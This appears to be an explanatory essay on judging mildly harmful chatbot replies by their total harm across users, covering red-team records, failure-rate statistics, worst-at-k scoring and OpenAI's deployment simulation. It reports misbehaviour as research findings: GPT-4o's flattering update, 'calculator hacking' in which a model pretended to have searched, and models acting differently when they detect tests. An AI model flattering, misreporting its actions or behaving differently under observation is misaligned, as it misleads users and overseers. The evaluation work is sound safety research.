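# Judging mildly harmful AI outputs by their effect across millions of users

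## Red teaming and the question of repetition

Red teaming is the practice of probing an AI system to find harmful or faulty behaviour. The term comes from military planning, where one team played the enemy, and was used in computer security before companies applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of what testers find is plainly dangerous, but often a reply is only slightly wrong. For example, a user describes a symptom that a doctor should see this week, and the model suggests waiting a fortnight to see if it passes. One such reply may harm nobody. To decide whether it matters, testers ask whether the model gives it consistently and what would happen if millions of people received it.

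### What testers do and what they write down

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, divides red teaming into four stages: a firm assembles a team and sets its objectives, the team writes prompts and enters them into the model, the team analyses the outputs, and the firm acts on the results. Testers may imitate fraudsters or try to get past a safety filter, but they also play ordinary users with innocent requests, for instance to see whether asking for health tips returns false medical information. Ofcom gives the example of AI Overviews, a Google search feature that told people that eating rocks can be healthy. The same kind of test would produce the fortnight reply, but that reply is not obviously absurd, so a tester would have to know how soon the symptom needs a doctor to see anything wrong with it.

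The tester keeps a transcript of one conversation with the model. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's outside testers commonly add the category of the finding, a risk level on a scale such as low, medium or high, and notes on how they chose that level.

Several things make a "low" rating more likely for the fortnight reply. The risk level applies to a single conversation, in which a polite assistant gives moderate-sounding advice. The tester probably invented the symptom, so no patient can later fall ill and show that the rating was wrong. Ahmad and colleagues explain that, after the campaign, staff must work out whether any existing policy covers an example and whether the example violates it. A reply that is merely too relaxed about timing may fall under no policy, and then somebody has to write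 one or change the behaviour the company wants from the model. According to Ofcom, firms respond in keeping with the severity and likelihood of the harms that testers expose, so an entry with a low severity rating and no figure for likelihood is easy to drop.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, reports that subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. It attributes such problems largely to resistance and inertia inside the organisations. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of the work.

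*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a better documented case. Before an update to the GPT-4o model in April 2025, some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, because the formal evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision. It also disclosed that the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, which does not include flattery. The testers had not identified the flattery, so the episode is only weak evidence for trusting hunches, but it is stronger evidence against dismissing a mild complaint about something that no existing evaluation measures.

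### The argument from scale

The case for taking the fortnight reply seriously, mild as it is, rests on repetition. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The model gives this reply consistently when a user describes the symptom.
2. Many people describe the symptom to the model.
3. Some of those who get the reply act on it.
4. The harms that result add up to a single total.

The conclusion is that the reply does a large amount of harm, although each instance of it looks minor. As it stands, this does not follow. "Many" people, and "some" of them, could come to a few dozen patients a year whose appointments slip by a few days with no effect on their health. The argument needs quantities, and a simple product has a place for each:

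Expected total harm = exposure × failure rate × uptake × harm per uptake

Exposure is the number of real conversations, in a stated period, in which the situation that can trigger the flaw arises. Here, those are conversations in which somebody describes this symptom and wants to know what to do, and there are far fewer of them than there are users of the product. The failure rate is the probability that the model gives the flawed reply when the situation arises. Testers can estimate it by asking the question many times, in many wordings.

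Uptake is the probability that a user who gets the flawed reply acts differently because of it. Someone who would have waited two weeks anyway does not count. Estimating uptake therefore requires a baseline of what users would have read, believed and done without the reply. Harm per uptake is the average harm to a user who acts on the reply. Most of those who wait may lose nothing, while a few lose a great deal. Anyone who would otherwise have waited a month counts as negative harm in this average, because the reply brought their visit forward.

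The factors can be multiplied because each applies only to the people counted by the one before. Of *N* conversations, a share *p* contains the flawed reply, a share *u* of the users who received it change course, and each of these users suffers harm *h* on average. The expected total harm is *N* × *p* × *u* × *h*, even if the failures come in clusters. The result is wrong, however, if the factors come from different groups of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 users describe the symptom clearly, get the flawed reply 2% of the time and follow it 10% of the time. Another 500 describe it vaguely, get the flawed reply 18% of the time and follow it 50% of the time. Then 46 people act on bad advice, one from the clear group and 45 from the vague one. Multiplying the overall averages, a 10% failure rate and a 30% uptake, gives only 30. The correct uptake is 46%, the rate among users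 who received the flawed reply.

The formula also shows how the demand for consistency can mislead. If the model suggests the fortnight once in fifty times, five million conversations will produce 100,000 flawed replies, though a tester may dismiss the fault as a fluke. A flawed reply that the model gives every time, to a question that 300 people a year ask, reaches only those 300. A flaw that few users meet can still do a lot of harm in total if the harm per uptake is great enough. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a flaw that millions meet but nobody acts on does no harm of this kind.

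Somebody could measure how often the model fails, how many people ask and how many act. The premise about adding is different because it is partly moral. It concerns whether a few more anxious days for each of ten thousand people add up to as much suffering as that of one person who dies of a late diagnosis. The formula sums harm across people, which presupposes that enough small harms can equal a large one.

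### Appearance, severity and total harm

When a reviewer writes "low" beside the fortnight reply, it is often unclear whether the word describes how bad the output looks, its severity (how bad the harm would be for one affected person), or the expected total harm across everyone who uses the model. A model that swears at a user produces an ugly transcript but usually does little injury. The fortnight reply reads well, but its severity may be grave for a person whose symptom was an early sign of something serious. Its total harm depends on numbers that no transcript contains.

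Some scoring schemes partly separate these. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives one score from 1 to 7 for the likelihood that a particular user comes to harm and another for the objective severity of that harm. Advice to take on a large debt gets the top likelihood score when the user has no income, even if it might look sensible to a reader who knew nothing about the user. This improves on judging the text alone, but both scores concern a single user, so they would be the same whether one person or a million people received the reply.

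Microsoft's testers met this difficulty in practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on their work on more than 100 of the company's products, recommends starting from a system's possible downstream impact. It also says that responsible-AI harms, the company's term for problems such as harmful or misleading content, are pervasive but difficult to measure, whereas the severity of security flaws is easier to rate. One reason is that a tester who has drawn a harmful reply from a prompt does not know how likely the same prompt is to produce it again. Another is that the same content may reach someone who sought it or someone who asked an innocent question, and these cases need to be judged differently. The fortnight reply answered an innocent question, and a single transcript shows only that its failure rate is above zero.

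### Why findings are not a sample

Red-team findings do not show how often users will get a harmful reply, because testers search for failures. If five out of twenty testers get a mildly harmful reply, it does not follow that a quarter of users would. When a prompt seems to expose a weakness, testers adjust their next prompts to exploit it, which Ofcom counts among the strengths of the method. They save the conversations that went wrong and have little reason to save those that went well. *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft's guide for companies that build on such models, suggests recording the date, an identifier, the prompt, the output and any notes for each finding. It has no entry for attempts that drew a sound reply, so the record cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Microsoft accordingly warns that red teaming is "not a replacement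 for systematic measurement" and that nobody should read the examples as a metric of how pervasive a harm is.

Red teaming can make a failure look more or less common than it is. Persistent testers turn up replies that ordinary users would almost never see. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a failure that took more than twenty exchanges to produce, since few ordinary users behave that way. But testers can also miss failures that patients would meet every day, because a healthy professional making up a symptom does not write like a frightened patient. Microsoft recommends recruiting ordinary users alongside people with an adversarial mindset, and medical experts for health care products. This widens the range of failures a team can find, but its findings are still not a representative sample. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an absence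 of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low, and results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a single failure reveals about how often a model fails, even when the prompts are independent and their number is known. If 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, produce exactly one harmful output, the odds that the model fails on 0.1% of such prompts rather than 0.05% rise by a factor of only about 1.5. But the same result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven on Kaur's figures, because one would expect two or three failures at the lower rate and about five at the higher. A single failure can therefore raise or lower an estimate of the failure rate, depending on which rates are compared and how many prompts the testers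 tried. Red-team records tend to omit the number of prompts.

Finding a failure is much better evidence that the flaw exists. If a tester reproduces the failure with a procedure that would raise a false alarm one time in twenty, Kaur's formula multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output at all by twenty, however rare the output is in ordinary use. The two calculations measure different things, and Kaur rejects comparing their figures as invalid.

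Even a properly counted harm rate depends on how the testers drew out the replies and the rule they used to score them, as well as on the model. A doctor who marks every fortnight reply as harmful will report a higher rate for the same model than a layman who lets most of them pass. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates (the share of attempts judged to have drawn an undesirable reply) often do not support conclusions about which system is safer.

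Benchmarks can measure how often a model fails, because they put the same fixed prompts to every model and score all the answers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. The advantage of red teaming is that testers can find faults nobody had thought to put into a benchmark. Microsoft recommends manual red teaming first, to learn what needs measuring, and then systematic measurement. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI moved from one to the other for its image generator, DALL-E 3. GPT-4 generated more prompts from the testers' prompts, and a GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote the requests that went against policy.

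For the fortnight reply, the equivalent would be several hundred descriptions of the symptom, written as people of different ages and degrees of worry would write them, each with a doctor's judgement of how soon that person needs an appointment. The resulting failure rate would still apply only to those prompts. If the seed prompts come from testers who were hunting for failures, they are likely to be harder than what patients type, so the share of bad replies may differ from the share patients get.

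## Consistency: how often the model gives the flawed answer

Saying that a model "consistently" tells people to wait a fortnight is a claim about probability. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives before it replies: the user's message, any earlier conversation, and whatever instructions or documents the company's software adds. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a single reply to *x* contains the flaw. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The failure rate is the average of *p*(*x*) over all the conversations that make up the exposure, so a common way of asking counts for more than a rare one.

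The rate depends on the scoring rule, so the tester has to choose a rule before measuring it. For example, two people can apply the rule "Advises waiting more than seven days when a doctor would want to see the patient within seven" and mostly agree. The rate also applies only to the model version and settings tested.

Two models can both give the flawed answer 10% of the time and still behave quite differently. Suppose one suggests the fortnight in a random tenth of its replies, whatever the wording. The other suggests it every time to the tenth of patients who call the symptom "a bit of a nuisance", and never to anyone else. A tester who asks one question twenty times will probably catch the first model's fault, but will see the second model's fault either every time or never, depending on whether the question includes that phrase. Testers therefore have to check separately whether the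 flaw persists when the same prompt is run again, when the wording changes, when a different kind of person asks, and when the company updates the model.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. Two replies that open differently, such as "This is usually harmless" and "How long have you had this?", will then differ further because each token depends on the ones before it. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which makes a test easier to repeat but leaves out the less likely replies that some users of an ordinary chatbot will get.

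Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models, three times each in fresh sessions, and listed the diagnoses, tests, referrals and other clinical concepts in the replies. For GPT-5.3, two replies to the same question by the same route shared on average about 65% of the concepts that appeared in either reply. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 62%. Much of the difference may be harmless, such as an extra test in one list. When GPT-5.4 searched the web before answering, repeated replies to the same question had only 17–18% of their cited pages in common.

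*ALLMTS* (2026) is closer to the fortnight reply because it concerns triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. A model with web search changed its urgency rating between runs in 13 of 50 scenarios. A system that worked through a clinical guideline step by step gave the correct rating on all ten runs in 47 of the 50. A model that only read the guideline before answering was almost as consistent but less accurate, and in one scenario it was wrong all ten times, an error that a test for variation alone would miss.

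Models can also be more consistent than people. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the models' ratings varied less than physicians' in all four scenarios, with a median standard deviation of 0.40 against 0.77 in one of them. This consistency helps patients when the advice is right, but when it is wrong, one model may repeat the same error to everyone, whereas physicians who disagree with one another at least send some patients to be seen in time.

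### Other wordings, other users, later versions

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording matters. They had a model paraphrase 309 requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, 25 times each, without any trick for getting past safeguards. They then estimated the probability of a harmful reply to every version. Some paraphrases changed it by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply. The chance rose to 19% for the worst of the 25 paraphrases, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". This example was selected for being extreme, and refusals may flip more abruptly than judgements about how long to wait. Still, a failure rate measured on one wording can be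 a very poor guide to the rate on another that a reader would take to mean the same.

The shifts measured in medical advice are smaller. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite clinical cases to make the patient sound more emotional or hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Physicians and five models then judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% against the physicians' majority view, slightly above the physicians' average of 90.5%. Its score fell by about ten percentage points when the patient wrote in a colourful style.

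Rewriting a case may change what a good doctor would advise, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 6.0 points on whether the patient needed a visit and Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.3, while the physicians gained 0.5. Each model's answer was the majority of three runs, which removes some random variation. However, the models are old by late-2026 standards, and most of them erred towards too much care, whereas the fortnight reply erred towards too little.

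A model can also behave differently in the app, which patients use, than through an API, the connection for programs that most researchers use. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 54% of replies through the API and 76% in ChatGPT, while GPT-5.4 did so in 77% through the API and 52% in ChatGPT. A follow-up question may bring out the detail that makes a symptom urgent, so an API test could overstate the app's failure rate for GPT-5.3 and understate it for GPT-5.4. The levels of care that replies named, such as self-care or an emergency department, differed little more between the API and ChatGPT than between repeated runs through one of them. This is somewhat reassuring for tests of advice about timing, but none of these sessions included the memories and past conversations that real users accumulate.

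Failure rates also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the share of ChatGPT's health replies with at least one flagged factual issue fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not publish the rate itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fell from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Updates do not always bring improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), four successive models scored 21.6, 23.3, 20.2 and 22.9 out of 100 on the Hard version of HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria that physicians wrote. These scores are averages over many kinds of question, so the advice about one symptom can get worse while the average rises. A tester who measured the fortnight reply in March has to measure it again after the next update.

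### What a handful of tries can establish

Suppose a tester asks once and gets the fortnight reply. The observed failure rate is 100%, but one try is too little evidence to trust that figure. A 95% confidence interval, computed here by the exact Clopper-Pearson method, excludes failure rates that would make the result too unlikely. If the true rate were below 2.5%, a single try would fail less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval excludes those rates and runs from 2.5% to 100%. Three failures in 20 tries give an interval of about 3% to 38%. With 30 failures in 200 tries, the same proportion, the interval narrows to about 10% to 21%.

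Even if every reply is sound, the tester can estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* sound replies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Twenty sound replies are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, and 300 sound replies with a rate of up to about 1%. Over five million conversations, a 1% failure rate would produce 50,000 flawed replies.

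A flaw that appears in one in fifty answers is easy to miss. A tester who asks twenty times has a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. The tester would have to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, and about 3,000 times to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point.

These figures assume that the tries are independent, that the tester fixed their number in advance, and that they resemble the conversations the tester wants to know about. Asking the same few questions over and over does not meet the last condition. If a tester draws *m* wordings at random from those that patients use and collects *k* replies to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

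Var(*p*)/*m* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*mk*)

Here Var(*p*) measures how much the failure probability differs between wordings, and the second term comes from randomness among replies to the same wording. More replies per wording shrink only the second term. For the model that always fails on one phrase and never otherwise, every wording produces either all failures or none, so 100 replies to each of 20 wordings contain no more information about the overall rate than 20 replies would. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, but treating all 2,000 replies as independent would give 0.7.

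For a fixed number of replies, asking each wording once gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate. Repeating a wording shows whether the model fails on it occasionally or always, which an engineer fixing the fault will want to know.

Grading errors also limit how accurately a low failure rate can be measured. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of sound replies as flawed, a model that fails once in a thousand times will appear to fail about eleven times in a thousand. A larger sample will make that figure look more precise without correcting the error.

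### Failures too rare to find by asking again

Even 3,000 tries are too few for some harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set. For each request, they took one greedy output, then drew 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. An automated judge scored every output.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one output each | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 samples each |
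|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger test also changed which models looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it no longer did. The right-hand column counts a request whether the model gave a harmful reply once in 10,000 times or 5,000 times, so it doesn't show failure rates. The column is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63% of the requests in the column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than this, at least on that model's refusals, though Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

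Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces the harmful output far more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates how often the original model would produce the harmful output.

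Suppose, with invented numbers, that the altered version fails half the time, and that each of its failures is 5,000 times less likely under the original. In 500 samples there will be about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, which divided by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 for the original. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of replies to estimate such a rate with any precision. Even at a rate of one in a thousand, ten failures in 10,000 replies leave a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

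The estimate is correct on average if the altered version can produce every failure the original can. It becomes erratic when the altered version tends to fail in different ways from the original, because the result then depends on a few outputs with very large weights. Angell and colleagues report that the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to innocent but leading questions, which are closer to the mild flaws discussed here. Testers need access to the model's internals, so they cannot use the method on a commercial chatbot from outside. Counting flawed replies in an ordinary sample is good enough for a flaw that appears in one reply in fifty.

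Even an accurate *p*(*x*) for every test prompt doesn't cover the many more prompts that users will send. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the worst of these. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest elicitation probability is roughly the level that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 exceeds. The researchers transform each probability into −log(−log *p*) and find that the top values fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to estimate the level that one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

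They tested the method mainly on attempts to get dangerous information from Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models they tried, this fell to 72%. The average error across these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release a model that will fail.

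The forecasts are fragile because they depend on only ten values, and a different set of test prompts can change the line fitted to them. For most of the tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many other ways. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to prompts of the same kind. They did not test the forecasts on users who ask differently from the testers, which is a likely source of error for a health chatbot.

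### At least once, or how many times

Jones and colleagues also calculate the probability that a harmful output occurs at least once in *n* conversations. Conversation *i* passes without it with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. If the conversations are independent, all of them pass with a probability equal to the product of these terms, so the probability of at least one occurrence is

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

The probability that a model ever gives a harmful output is the right quantity to measure when that output would be catastrophic. If a single working recipe for a weapon could kill thousands of people, a developer wants that probability to be tiny and has little use for a forecast of how many times the model will give one. The probability can be high even when no single prompt is likely to succeed, because small chances accumulate over many attempts.

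The probability of at least one flawed reply is useless for judging the fortnight reply. At a failure rate of 2%, it passes 99% after 228 conversations. Over five million conversations it is practically 1, and it would remain so even if engineers cut the failure rate a thousandfold, to one in 50,000. Yet that cut would reduce the expected number of flawed replies from 100,000 to 100, and presumably reduce the harm too. A developer who reported only the probability of at least one flawed reply could not show this improvement.

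The expected number is the sum of the *pᵢ*. To turn it into expected harm, one weights each conversation by that user's uptake, *uᵢ*, and harm per uptake, *hᵢ*:

∑ *pᵢuᵢhᵢ*

This is the formula for expected total harm before averaging.

The expected number of harmful outputs and the probability of at least one are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when both are small. Angell and colleagues treat them as equal in an example with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number is one a day, but the probability of at least one is only 63%, and about a quarter of days would have two or more. Adding up each query's chance of harm gives the correct expected number even when failures come in clusters, but multiplying the chances that each query is harmless can then overstate the probability of at least one failure.

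For a catastrophic output, testers should look for the prompts with the highest failure probability, however odd, because those contribute most of the risk. For a mild flaw, they need the average failure rate over ordinary prompts in realistic proportions. Deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with a new model, can supply this. The average can still depend on a few prompts. If one wording in a hundred always draws the fortnight reply and the others never do, the failure rate is 1%, and a test with twenty randomly chosen wordings has an 82% chance of missing the flaw.

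### The worst of *k* answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures consistency with worst-at-*k*. A tester scores several replies to each prompt, takes the lowest score among *k* of them, and averages these lowest scores over all prompts. Suppose nine out of ten replies to a patient score 0.8 and one scores 0.1. Their average score is 0.73. A random selection of five replies includes the bad one half the time, so worst-at-5 is 0.45, and worst-at-10 is 0.1.

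OpenAI's recent HealthBench results are averages, reported without worst-at-*k* scores. An average of 55 could come from replies that are all mediocre or from a mixture of excellent and dangerous ones. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the version of GPT-5.6 Sol then new to ChatGPT scores 55.0, against 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, OpenAI reports 54.0 for that version. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of another model, reports 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5 after a similar adjustment for length.

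Other medical benchmarks do report the worst replies. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), with ten replies to each of 60 cases, the scores of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds between *k* = 1 and *k* = 10. MedGPT, a specialist medical model, lost about a third. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*, ran the same kind of test on 74 dental cases with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Adding a reply can never raise the minimum, so the steady fall they report for every model was bound to happen, and its steepness is more informative. The drop was smallest for multiple-choice questions and largest for conversations in which the model had to get the facts from a simulated patient, as it would with someone worried about a symptom. Several of the researchers work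 for the company that makes MedGPT, one of the strongest models in their comparison.

The way the score falls as more replies are sampled can also help separate random faults from faults tied to particular prompts. When each reply is either right or wrong, worst-at-*k* is the share of prompts on which all *k* replies are right. In *CARM* (2026), a Qwen3.5-9B model scored 70% on mathematics problems with one answer and 44% with sixteen. If every problem had carried the same 30% risk of error, the score for sixteen answers would have been a few per cent at most. The model must therefore have been almost always right on many problems and often wrong on others. *CARM* cautions that the measure does not test robustness to changed or adversarial prompts.

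Worst-at-*k* therefore helps identify health questions on which a model is erratic, but it does not measure the failure rate. A low minimum may come from advice to wait a fortnight, a missing remark about diet, or a grader's mistake, and taking the lowest of many scores makes it more likely that the reported score is a mistake. A model that always advises waiting a fortnight may even get the same middling score at every *k*, because the rest of its answer is good. Measuring that flaw requires scoring the timing advice separately and counting how often it is wrong.

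## Exposure: how often real users meet the flaw

Suppose testers give the model 400 descriptions of a symptom, and 4% of its replies contain flawed advice. The product handles ten million conversations a month, but most are about recipes, spreadsheets or homework and cannot trigger the flaw. If one in 10,000 describes the symptom, exposure is 1,000 conversations a month, and a 4% failure rate means 40 flawed replies. Applying the 4% rate to all ten million conversations would wrongly give 400,000.

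The 4% may also be wrong. Suppose 80% of the testers' prompts were full paragraphs, and the model fails on 2% of those. The other 20% were only a few words long, and it fails on 12% of those. If 70% of real patients send only a few words, the failure rate among patients is 9%, and 90 of them get the flawed reply.

Testers can measure the failure rate on each kind of message with prompts they write themselves, but they need users' conversations to learn how common each kind is. They also have to know which kinds to distinguish, and a team that never thought of very short messages won't account for them. If the team instead draws its prompts at random from real conversations, each kind appears about as often as it does in real use, and nobody has to know those frequencies in advance.

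### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that does this, deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
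3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how many replies the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

If a patient described the symptom to the old model in March, that conversation would thus become a test for the new model, including the spelling mistakes and any earlier messages. The patient never sees the new reply, so it can do no harm.

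The simulation covers a single reply. If the new model asks how long the symptom has lasted, the test ends there and doesn't include the advice the model would give after the patient answers. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may not hold for triage, where the answer to one question can change the advice.

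The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking graded them for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task. The researchers made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release in March, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The published GPT-5.4 results use the April forecasts, which the team made after the release but did not fit to the outcomes.

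Real conversations also contain fewer signs that a test is under way, which matters because models may behave differently when they detect one. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of each group of conventional evaluations as tests. Those evaluations were mostly exam questions, coding tasks and staged temptations to cheat, so a well-written prompt from an imaginary patient might be harder to recognize as a test.

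### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs of category and release, measured on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. The simulation evidently distinguishes rare misbehaviour from common misbehaviour well. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns. The correlation does not show that the forecasts were close, because forecasts that were all three times too low would correlate perfectly. The median error was 1.5-fold, so about half of the forecasts missed by more than that.

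Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no failures from any model and so gave no prediction. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the gap was narrower, with the simulation correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

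A much simpler method, which assumes that every category keeps its rate from the previous model, predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates about as well as the simulation. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the researchers' preregistered measure was no better. The researchers point out that it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This split favors the simulation, because assuming no change by definition works badly where changes are large, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. Still, developers run such tests mainly to get warning of large changes, and a method that assumes no change can't provide it.

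The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate with GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product, since what users wrote had not changed. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that without these differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a different procedure for generating replies, which they have since replaced. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search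 run today may not return what it returned in March. A chatbot that looks up medical guidance before it answers would have the same problem.

The rates also changed while the model stayed the same. In a typical category, they varied more within one release than from one release to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the system's instructions explain an unknown part of this. The season alone would be enough to change the mix of health questions, so a failure rate for cough advice measured on July's conversations may not predict January's rate well.

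### What the simulation leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations leave out some of the ways people use ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues excluded users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding tool Codex. They also studied only the Thinking versions of each model, which reason at length before replying. Some of these exclusions could matter for health advice, because someone with an embarrassing symptom has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat and someone with a rash may attach a photograph. The failure rate among these people could be higher or lower than among the rest.

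OpenAI puts the method's detection floor in these experiments at one in 200,000 messages. That rate is measured across messages on every subject, so it combines exposure with the failure rate. If one message in 10,000 describes the symptom and the model fails 2% of the time, the fortnight reply appears once in 500,000 messages, which is below the floor. A product that handles a billion messages a day would still give that reply 2,000 times a day.

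Testers can avoid this problem by first searching for conversations that describe the symptom and then replaying only those. Replaying five thousand of them would yield about 100 flawed replies, enough for a usable estimate of the failure rate. The share of all messages that the search finds gives the exposure. The search has to find vague messages as well as clear ones, or the sample will be biased again. Williams and colleagues propose similar oversampling for rare catastrophic failures.

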